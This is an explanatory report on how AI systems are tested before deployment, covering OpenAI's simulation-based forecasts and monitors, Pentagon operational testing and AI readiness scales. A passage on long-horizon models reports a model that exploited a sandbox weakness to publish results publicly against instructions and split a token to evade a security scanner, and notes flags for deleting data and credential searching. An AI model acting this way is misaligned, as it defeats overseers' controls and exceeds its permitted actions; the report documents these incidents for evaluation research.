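Deployment simulation is easier for chat than for coding agents. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and what it does next depends on what it gets back from files, servers and other programs. Recreating all of them as they were on a particular day is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

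Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge, also a language model, was shown a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. This was a favorable setting, because the researchers had adjusted the simulation over eight rounds against a judge they were also improving. In the later simulation of Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

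OpenAI used that simulation as safety evidence when it released Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Both models did the same tasks with the same simulated tools, so the comparison is better than one between two separate samples. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials.

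The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers misbehavior that is part of a broader plan. By the arithmetic used for driving, finding no such flags in 54,218 tasks rules out only rates above about one in 18,000, even if the monitor catches every case.

A simulated tool is also least reliable when a model does something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported on a model built to work alone for very long periods. In a limited trial with employees, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. It was told to post some results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another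 task, the model split a password-like token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

Records of earlier models would be a poor guide to this behavior. They don't show how the sandbox would respond to an attack that no earlier model had tried, so the simulator would have to invent the response. A simulated sandbox has the real one's weaknesses only if the simulator happens to reproduce them. OpenAI discovered the problem because it was closely watching a small group of users. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor.

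### Conversations missing from the sample

The main ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software that connects directly to the models, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which people may choose for sensitive subjects. Its rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. A behavior that is rare in that part could be common elsewhere, for example when companies use the model to process documents.

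Rare behavior is a bigger problem. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million, but a popular chatbot would produce it repeatedly. That could matter a great deal if the failure is giving instructions that help someone build a weapon, though it hardly matters for a rude reply. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the imbalance, but this only helps if someone knows which conversations those are. They and OpenAI recommend keeping adversarial tests, in which experts try to make the model fail.

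The audit for unlisted misbehavior has a similar limit. It found no new kind in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers conclude that none occurred at a rate above about 0.003%, which would be expected to produce about 20 cases. But this assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, in which the audit was run on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1 and would have discovered calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was relatively easy to find because it was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

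### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI built the simulation, chose the categories, supplied the conversations and measured the outcome. Registering the forecasts in advance made it harder to adjust them to fit the results. The company also published its failed hypothesis and its mistakes, including a copying error that had made the simulation look better than it was.

But registration can't correct a bad grader. The same graders, also OpenAI models, counted misbehavior in both the simulated and the real conversations. If they miss some kind of deception in both, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be too low. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, because the company tested it against the same definition of sepsis used to build it. Having people outside OpenAI grade a sample of conversations would help reveal such errors.

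Outsiders rarely get that kind of access. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that a company's staff can usually examine everything, while independent researchers can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Bengio and colleagues list this imbalance, along with the evaluation gap, among the main obstacles to managing AI risk.

Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could forecast a model's behavior using public data. They ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using older models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison between companies' models, although the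 study validated the method only on OpenAI's. An outside researcher could make such a forecast for any model they can query, but would need the company's records to check it.

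## Testing military AI before it reaches the field

OpenAI supplied the graders that judged its own forecasts. The American armed services had a similar conflict of interest, because each tested the weapons it wanted to buy. In 1983 Congress created an independent office in the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational testing. In these tests, typical users try a weapon under realistic combat conditions.

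The office now has a manual for testing AI, but it doesn't cover language models, which the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy within 30 days of their release. The office has also lost most of its civilian staff. Supporters of faster fielding argue that the armed forces can learn more by using AI than by testing it first, and experience with drones in Ukraine partly supports this.

### The Sergeant York gun

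The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed guns on a tank chassis, meant to shoot down helicopters and attack aircraft near the front line. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that the Army planned to buy 614 of these systems for $4.04 billion and to have the first ones ready in about six and a half years. To save time, the Army used proven components, supervised the contractors lightly and scheduled less testing than usual before production. In May 1981 it gave Ford Aerospace a contract with three yearly production options at fixed prices. The options came due on set dates regardless of how the gun had performed by then, and officials were under pressure to exercise them on time because the prices were favorable.

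Early test results were good enough to support going ahead. GAO's Connor (1984) told the Senate that, by Ford's own assessment, the gun had met 18 of 26 specifications in one set of tests. In a five-day trial at Fort Bliss, Texas, crews hit moving targets and engaged several aircraft, even with some jamming. But the contractor maintained the guns and helped process the data, and the gun had trouble keeping up with tanks. It also had not yet met the specification for its chance of hitting an aircraft that wasn't maneuvering.

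The Army had also planned a durability test of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. It fired only about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. According to Connor, the Army's summary for Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer test events than planned, which sounds like a problem with scheduling rather than reliability.

Two sets of tests in 1985 gave very different impressions of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In the first, engineers checked production guns against the contract, and the guns met 141 of 163 specifications. In the second, testers tried for the first time to see how the gun would perform in a realistic battle. The Army concluded that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. The Pentagon's new test office concluded that it was only marginally better than other available air defenses, could not perform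 its mission and broke down too often for combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the office's view and cancelled the program in August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. By then the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion, according to Time's *Son of the Sergeant York*.

Ford's gun met 87% of its specifications, but Army evaluators considered seven of its 22 failures particularly significant, including shortfalls in target detection and in surviving enemy countermeasures. A weapon that meets most of its specifications can still be useless if it cannot find its target. Ford's warranty covered only the specifications, as measured in controlled tests, so it did not protect the Army if a gun met them all and then failed in battle.

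The Sergeant York program illustrates the problem the 1983 law was meant to prevent, although the gun's worst results came after the law. The Army had ordered 146 guns before anyone tested one in realistic conditions. In a 1985 review, GAO found too little operational testing before production in every major system it examined, including the F/A-18 fighter and the B-1B bomber. Under the law, full production can't begin until the office's director has reported to Congress that the tests were adequate and confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Low-rate initial production can start earlier, though GAO warned that it sometimes needs similar caution.

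### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

In December 2024, the Department of Defense's test office issued its rules for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101*. The manual divides an AI system's data into four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Available to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model its task | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can and can't do | Yes, shared with the testers |
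| Independent test | Measure how it would perform in operational use | No |

The independent set must not contain any example from the other three sets. It has to represent real operations and include mistaken inputs and conditions unlike those in the training data. Keeping it secret prevents a developer from tuning a model to the test, deliberately or not. Secrecy doesn't ensure that the test is realistic, because the manual tells testers to build the set from existing scenarios, such as those used in defense planning. Planners for Future Combat Systems expected the wrong kind of war, and a secret test set built on their scenarios would have contained the same mistake.

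Testers must also examine the model inside the complete system and with its human operators. They must consider whether compressing the model to fit different hardware affects it, and whether users notice and react when the system does something unexpected. Live-fire tests, which measure how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include attempts to corrupt the model's data and to deceive the model. After fielding, testers must help detect changes in the incoming data and support a way to return to an earlier version.

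These rules are demanding, but they apply mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as image-recognition systems usually do. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them "mature".

### New models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum built around speed. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, orders a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Officials are to treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. They could still hold a model back, since the order concerns only the ability to deploy it quickly, but the memorandum specifies no safety test that a model must pass before deployment.

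The memorandum also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it doesn't estimate either risk. It calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, network authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification" and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, but the words "other policies" imply that testing is itself an obstacle. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board therefore can't waive the operational tests that the law requires, but it could presumably waive parts of the AI manual, which is department policy.

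Language models wouldn't need a waiver, because the manual, which contains the Pentagon's most detailed test rules, doesn't apply to them. The Pentagon has also set its tightest deadline for these models.

The deadline also conflicts with the time existing approvals take. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authorization to operate, which software needs before it can run on a military network. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, so approval for an office cloud doesn't extend to a device in the field.

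A model can become outdated while it waits for authorization. The four ChatGPT models in OpenAI's forecasting study came out within about seven months, so a model that waited six months could be two versions behind when first used. The authorization process also produces little evidence about the model's behavior, because it mainly concerns network security.

Courtney suggests saving time by authorizing a whole platform once instead of each model on it. An obvious candidate is GenAI.mil, through which the Pentagon intends to give language models to its three million military and civilian personnel. Authorizing the platform once is reasonable for network security, because the servers and access controls stay the same when the model changes. But it would not detect a change in the model's behavior, such as the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic while the platform stayed the same.

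### Different standards of evidence

Courtney also finds that each service sets its own standards for evidence about AI. The services differ on which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample must be and which attacks testers should try. If the Air Force had certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would evaluate it from scratch and have no obligation to read the Air Force's results.

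Some of that repetition is justified, because a turbine at sea may fail in different ways from an aircraft engine. Courtney accepts that different uses need different safety arguments, but objects only to the lack of a common standard of proof. With such a standard, the Navy could identify which Air Force tests applied to ships and repeat only the others. Congress has ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, but it isn't due until June 2027.

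In the meantime, Courtney proposes a joint certification board that would match the amount of scrutiny to the risk.

| Tier | Examples | Proposed process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, administrative work | Automated security scans and benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis, logistics, predicting repairs | A 15-day review when one service adopts a model that another has certified |
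| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case, meaning a structured safety argument, under the AI manual |

With the tiers, testers would not have to spend months on a tool that drafts memos, but the same language model can belong in all three. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the military has integrated Anthropic's Claude into Maven, a system that helps select targets. A certificate would therefore have to cover a particular use of a model and lapse when the use changed. Tier 3 also depends on a manual that doesn't cover generative AI, so the most dangerous uses of language models would face the strictest requirement with no procedure for meeting it.

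### Staff cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 were filled at the time. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 positions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

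The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the office now has almost four programs for each authorized civilian position, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had more programs to assess, some in unfamiliar fields. Stopping a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

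Oversight of fast programs is especially thin. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO found the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in February 2026 on the middle tier pathway, the Pentagon's faster route for new weapons. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Its staff worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The services have their own test agencies, so the other 95 or so efforts may still have been tested. But the Army's own evaluation of the Sergeant York was much more favorable than the independent office's.

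GAO's evidence about the effects of the cuts comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in emphasizing the damage. GAO has not confirmed any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office missed. The figure of 15 is for a single month, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the cuts caused. By May 2026, the Pentagon had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing.

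The cuts may also delay rules for language models. The office wrote the AI manual and would presumably have to extend it to generative AI, but one of the two divisions it closed was responsible for emerging technologies.

### What defeated drones in the field

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and engineers about why the American military has been slow to adopt autonomous drones. Several of the examples involve equipment that had worked elsewhere.

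The Switchblade, a drone that flies into its target and costs roughly $100,000, performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the jamming there. Jamming can break the link between drone and pilot and block satellite navigation. It is so common in Ukraine that many units now control drones through fiber-optic cables. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's test office has lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields.

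Limited onboard computing is another problem, because the best object-recognition models for computers small enough to fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A laboratory score alone would not show this drop, but the manual's instruction to consider the effects of compression addresses it directly.

Enemies also try to deceive the software. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. An enemy can therefore change the mix of inputs on purpose. In the first section's example, the system failed on 10% of unusual inputs but only 0.2% of all inputs in testing. An enemy who made half of all inputs unusual would raise the overall failure rate to about 5%, or 25 times the test result.

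The Army's Shadow drone failed for more ordinary reasons. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired other drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow in 2014. The Shadow had flown hundreds of thousands of hours, mostly gathering intelligence for ground troops, but it took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were also too busy to deal with its technical problems. The long records of the drone and the helicopter didn't show how the two would work together.

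More testing doesn't always prevent such failures. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 and was cleared for operations in 2019, after six years of development and assessment. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

### The case for learning in use

If a test range can't reproduce an enemy who keeps adapting, the field may be the best place to find out what works. The January memorandum calls for putting AI in operators' hands and "gathering feedback within days not years". Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Some American systems struggled in Ukraine, but other American companies did better there once they developed and tested their drones on the battlefield.

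Delay can also kill people. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles arrived years late in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to a study Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes remained imprecise. A unit that waited a year for a better-tested version would lose most of its drones in the meantime. Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech, quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

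The argument is sound if users record failures, developers correct them quickly, and each failure does limited harm. Cheap drones in Ukraine come close to meeting these conditions. Pilots can often see when a drone misses, manufacturers can change the next batch, and a failed drone costs little. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

The American military has a worse record of reporting failures. Units began leaving their Shadow drones behind on combat deployments, but the Army kept pairing the drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, and was still publishing papers in favor of the pairing months after announcing that it would end. Steckler's squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and recommends anonymous channels for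 reporting systems that don't work.

Failures of language models can be harder to notice than those of drones. When a drone misses, its target is still standing, but an intelligence analyst may never learn that a summary left out the most important fact. The memorandum calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not for a count of failures. Usage figures were among the evidence that misled OpenAI about its sycophantic update. Courtney adds that the memorandum's monthly reports focus on new capabilities, not on fielded ones whose performance is getting worse.

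The 30-day directive could help the military fix faults sooner, because a six-month authorization would delay a repair as much as a new model. But each replacement makes part of the operating record out of date. Ukraine also gets feedback from combat every day, whereas an American unit in peacetime can learn whether a chatbot drafts good memos, but not how a drone copes with an enemy's latest jammer.

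Harm is hardest to limit in weapons and targeting. Steckler reports that the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. Uncrewed systems make it easier to learn from failures before fielding. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, recommends adapting test safety rules to reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew. Testers could then try more dangerous conditions sooner, which would save time without leaving troops to discover faults in combat.

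Steckler thinks field testing may be enough for cheap drones with narrow abilities, but wants close scrutiny of systems that carry out complex operations. Targeting software shows why such systems need it. An official told reporters that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. If 1% of those were wrong, human reviewers would have to catch 50 errors a day. With the same number of reviewers as before image recognition, each target would get at most about a fiftieth of the attention. Withdrawing the software after a mistaken strike could prevent another, but people would already have been killed or injured.

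## Readiness scales designed for AI

Software that helps select targets in real operations could reach level 9, the top of the ordinary readiness scale, because that level requires success in real missions but no measured error rate. Several groups have designed readiness scales for AI to address this and other gaps, such as the quality of the training data and whether operators understand the system. But the evidence for these scales is mostly worked examples, which can't show that systems with higher scores do less harm.

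### What the ordinary levels leave out

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. An image-recognition model trained mostly on desert scenes might do well in a desert exercise but badly in a jungle. A strict assessor could treat the jungle as a new environment and lower the score, as NASA's rules require. But the assessor would have to know what was in the training data, because a change that doesn't affect how a camera works, such as snow on the ground, may greatly affect the model's performance.

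Ordinary levels also don't record how general a capability is. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted AI technologies by readiness and generality in a 2020 report for the European Commission, and found that only narrow applications reached the highest levels. A robotaxi service on the mapped streets of one city can be at level 9 while a car that drives anywhere is still a research project. A readiness level for "self-driving" therefore means little until someone specifies where the car has to drive.

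Chatbots are an apparent exception to this pattern. They are very general and millions of people use them, but this use proves only that a chatbot is good enough for some purposes. The same model could be at level 9 for drafting emails and at level 4 for advising patients.

The third complaint is about trust. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, argue that the ordinary scale assumes a human controller, who brings values and an understanding of context that engineers never had to build in. An autonomous spacecraft takes over some of that person's authority, so its operators need grounds for relying on its decisions and need to know when not to. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which people first assumed that automation was perfect, then quickly lost confidence after an error.

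### Did generative AI skip the middle levels?

Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, wants governments to keep generative AI out of weapon control until researchers can predict its hallucinations, the plausible but false outputs it sometimes produces. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, reports that part of her argument concerns readiness levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover academic research, 4 to 6 maturation, and 7 to 9 integration into a working system. Military researchers spent 30 years maturing drones, but companies took generative AI from the laboratory to the market without such a period, and so lost the chance to learn its limits from early failures.

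A readiness level depends on what someone has demonstrated, however long that took, so the comparison with drones doesn't prove that anything is missing. The more serious problem is that levels 5 and 6 require tests in a relevant environment, which has to imitate a particular use. A general-purpose chatbot has no such environment until somebody chooses a use for it. Cummings's argument therefore works best when applied to one use at a time. A hospital or an air force that adopts a language model for a dangerous task can still test it for that task at the middle levels, even though the model is already on the market.

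Carchidi acknowledges that organizations have mostly used language models where mistakes do limited damage, which makes the missing stage less alarming. That argument is weaker now that the American military has connected a language model to a system that helps select targets.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) suggests that the middle levels would not have been enough anyway. It sorts California self-driving car crashes from 2023 into four kinds. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. In the remaining 17%, the car failed to detect an object or planned wrongly. Developers had anticipated only these last two kinds, and the others, which made up 83% of the crashes,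 became apparent only on real roads.

The 83% figure depends on how Cummings classified the crashes, and a driver who hits a braking car may have been following too closely. Still, the pattern fits a weakness of testing in a relevant environment, which reproduces only the hazards that people thought of. Cummings concludes that countries should build physical test ranges for military AI, because developers who rely on simulation alone may never find some faults. She also rejects a general ban on AI in weapons as impractical, because the same technology runs household devices and plans aircraft routes. However, she considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

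### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted NASA's scale for ordinary software teams. They came from companies and research institutions including Spotify, Nvidia, MIT and NASA. They considered the full spacecraft process excessive for most machine learning, but their main concern was that teams develop models on a few tidy datasets, with little thought for the product or its users.

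The last three rows of this table follow a summary by Hobbs and colleagues.

| Level | Stage | What the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A sound mathematical idea, with no data required |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in simulations or on public test data |
| 3 | System development | Well-organized prototype code with its own tests |
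| 4 | Proof of concept | Results on real data from the intended use, and a discussion of possible harm |
| 5 | Capability | A handover from researchers to a team that builds the product |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, checked against changes in the data |
| 7 | Integration | Tests inside the larger system for specific uses, with the risks quantified |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Stress tests and limited live trials, followed by a decision on release |
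| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring for declining performance |

A project must pass a review before it moves up a level. At level 0, the head of the research team can do the review alone. Engineers join at level 3, and product managers usually get involved at level 4. A short document called a TRL Card accompanies the project and records its methods, findings and any ethical concerns, so that people who join later can learn what the earlier teams did. A system made of several parts gets the level of its least mature part.

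Projects can also move back down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". At level 2, for example, a team may find that its method needs more basic research and return to an earlier stage. According to Hobbs and colleagues, any change to a deployed system in response to monitoring or user feedback sends it from level 9 back to level 7.

Level 4 is the most useful addition for safety. Lavin and colleagues report that this stage reveals differences between clean research data and messy real-world data. Such a review might have helped Google's retinal screening system, because a trial on every photograph from a busy clinic would have shown how many the system rejected. It would have helped only if someone had insisted on unsorted photographs, since carefully selected real images could also have passed as representative.

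Lavin and colleagues also argue that teams often skip level 5 and put a researcher's model straight into a product. Naming the stage makes it easier to see when a team has skipped it. They call their framework proven and illustrate it with projects in medical diagnosis, consumer software, satellite imagery and particle physics. These examples help explain the process, but they can't show how the same projects would have turned out without it.

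### Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels

Hobbs and colleagues proposed two nine-point scales, one for readiness and one for trust. They belonged to a group formed in 2019 by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

The readiness scale has four strands: assurance (how far tests have shown that the system behaves correctly), context (how close the test setting is to real use), implementation (the state of the software) and operations (how well the system works with its operators). A system's level on the trust scale depends on who finds its performance acceptable and, from level 2, understandable. At levels 1 and 2 this is the designer, and at levels 3 and 4 it is a tester. Levels 5 to 8 require an operator's acceptance, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in the operational environment, and finally across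 many conditions, including some known to cause errors. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

A spacecraft that docks itself with another illustrates the readiness scale. Suppose that a company trains a neural network to do the steering.

- At level 2, the network steers a single point in a simplified simulation.
- At level 5, it controls a stand-in for the spacecraft on the ground, in real time, with operators watching.
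- At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practices docking with a spacecraft that exists only in a computer, so it has nothing to hit.
- At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages. The network works out each maneuver and asks the operators for permission to carry it out. After docking, the operators separate the spacecraft and repeat the exercise from other angles and in different light.
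- At level 9, the system has succeeded in several programs, and people continue to monitor it.

This sequence lets engineers test the network in space before they risk a second spacecraft, which is important because a collision in orbit could create debris that causes further collisions. NASA has introduced autonomy gradually in a similar way. It let software choose some of the Opportunity rover's scientific targets only after the rover had worked on Mars for almost six years, when the main mission was over and a mistake would have done less harm.

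Scoring operators' trust separately from a system's technical maturity can reveal a mismatch between the two. Operators who place high trust in an immature system are overconfident, and they may ignore a mature system if they don't trust it. The hospital staff who left most sepsis alerts unacknowledged would have scored low on trust, however mature the alarm was technically.

The trust scale measures acceptance, and people can accept a system they shouldn't. Level 8 guards against this by exposing operators to conditions that cause errors, but this covers only errors that testers already know how to provoke.

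### The AI Readiness Level of Browne, Pike and Bailey

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposed an AI Readiness Level for national security. A system must meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, described the criteria and their difficulties in a 2025 paper.

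| Criterion | What assessors check | Why it is hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system stays within its orders, the law and ethical limits | How much alignment is enough is partly a value judgment |
| Justified confidence | Whether test results, including results under stress, support relying on it | It may take thousands of test cases |
| Governance | Whether people oversee it, track its versions and can shut it down | A program can have formal procedures that accomplish little |
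| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data represent the mission | Nobody has data from a future war |
| Human readiness | Whether operators and commanders know its limits | Evaluators may have to rely on opinion, and training needs a nearly finished system |

Justified confidence is the criterion closest to a safety claim. Browne and Bailey want assessors to consider error rates together with the consequences of errors, so a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. But the framework doesn't set numerical thresholds, so two programs could apply very different standards and both report that they had met the minimum.

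Browne, Pike and Bailey applied their scale to hypothetical systems and found that many with high ordinary readiness levels fell short on the new criteria. This result was almost inevitable, because adding five requirements can only lower a system's standing or leave it unchanged, and anyone who invents the examples can decide which requirements they fail. The exercise illustrates the scale's purpose but doesn't show how often real systems have these gaps.

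Browne and Bailey argue that the framework would force program managers to document problems they might otherwise overlook and to tell commanders about any that remain. They don't claim it would eliminate risk. A commander with an urgent need could still use a system that only partly met a criterion, but would know about the shortfall and could plan around it. Browne and Bailey recommend having an independent team do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic. The Pentagon could apply a lighter version of the framework to low-risk software, such as a logistics tool.

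### The Unified AI Readiness Level of Vasquez and colleagues

Vasquez and colleagues use the same name and abbreviation, AI Readiness Level (AIRL), for a different scale. Their scale combines the European Commission's version of the nine levels, Lavin and colleagues' framework, and a 2019 model by Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues that scores data and other requirements separately. It is designed to let a person or a language model assign a level from a written description of a project.

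The assessor first finds the most realistic setting in which the project has produced results, and assigns an evidence level from 1 to 9. Plans don't count, and a project doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made model it uses. To account for generality, if the description claims a broad capability but the evidence covers a narrow one, the assessor assigns the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim.

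The assessor then looks for admitted weaknesses in six areas: the definition of the task, the availability of data, the quality of the data, the legal right to use them, access to expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each area gets a cap of 9 (no limit), 6 or 4, depending on how serious the problem is. The provisional level is

level = min(evidence level, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, certification cap)

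where *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the six caps. The certification cap is 7 for a system in a regulated field, such as medicine, if the description doesn't state that a regulator has approved it. Otherwise it is 9.

One of the projects they scored was a thesis on an image model that its developer had made available to the public on a cloud platform. The assessor read this as a prototype in real use and gave it an evidence level of 7. The final level was 4. Since the certification cap can't go below 7, at least one of the six areas must have had a cap of 4:

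level = min(7, 4, …) = 4

Vasquez and colleagues consider the evidence level of 7 debatable, because making a model publicly available is not the same as testing it in a trial with real users. A level of 5 or 6 would have led to the same result here.

The RAIL software divides this work among several language models. One assigns the evidence level. Six others each look for problems in a single area and can cap the level, but must quote the passage that justifies the cap. An ordinary program then takes the minimum of the assigned level and the caps. A final reviewer, also a language model, can confirm or lower the result but can't raise it. This design prevents an impressive test result from outweighing an unresolved legal problem, and the quotations let a person check each cap.

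However, a minimum is sensitive to mistakes. If each of the six assessors wrongly capped 5% of sound projects, independently of the others, about 26% of sound projects would have at least one unjustified cap, which the final reviewer could not remove.

The treatment of missing information is a more serious weakness. If a description doesn't mention one of the six areas, that area gets no cap. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because a short description can't cover everything, and a language model might otherwise invent problems. But the rule penalizes developers for admitting that their data are poor, since they could avoid the cap by not mentioning the data. A description of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, would have triggered no cap if its writer thought that billing codes were an adequate way to identify sepsis. Under GAO's method, by contrast, assessors can ask for the missing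 information.

### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tried the method on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from one institution in Mexico. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, each thesis's title, abstract and conclusions, along with a summary of its experiments. The model scored each thesis under the original readiness scale, the European Commission's AI version and the new scale. A panel of assessors running on the same model then applied the new scale with RAIL.

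| Thesis | Original scale | AI-adapted scale | New scale, one assessor | New scale, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brito, 2024 (the public image model) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Olguin, 2023 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Alvarez, 2023 (detecting tomatoes) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Gante, 2023 (simulation only) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all ten | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Averages of readiness levels can mislead, but the individual scores here show a similar pattern. Nine of the ten theses scored higher on the AI-adapted scale than on the original, and the tenth scored the same. Six were at level 7 on the adapted scale, where a prototype works in its operational environment.

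The spread shows that the choice of scale can change a project's rating by up to three levels, even when the assessor and the evidence stay the same. It can also change which project looks more mature. Brito's thesis rates higher than Olguin's on the original scale, lower under the new method, and the same on the AI-adapted scale. The original scale and the new method have similar averages, 4.7 and 4.5, but only five of the ten theses received the same level under both.

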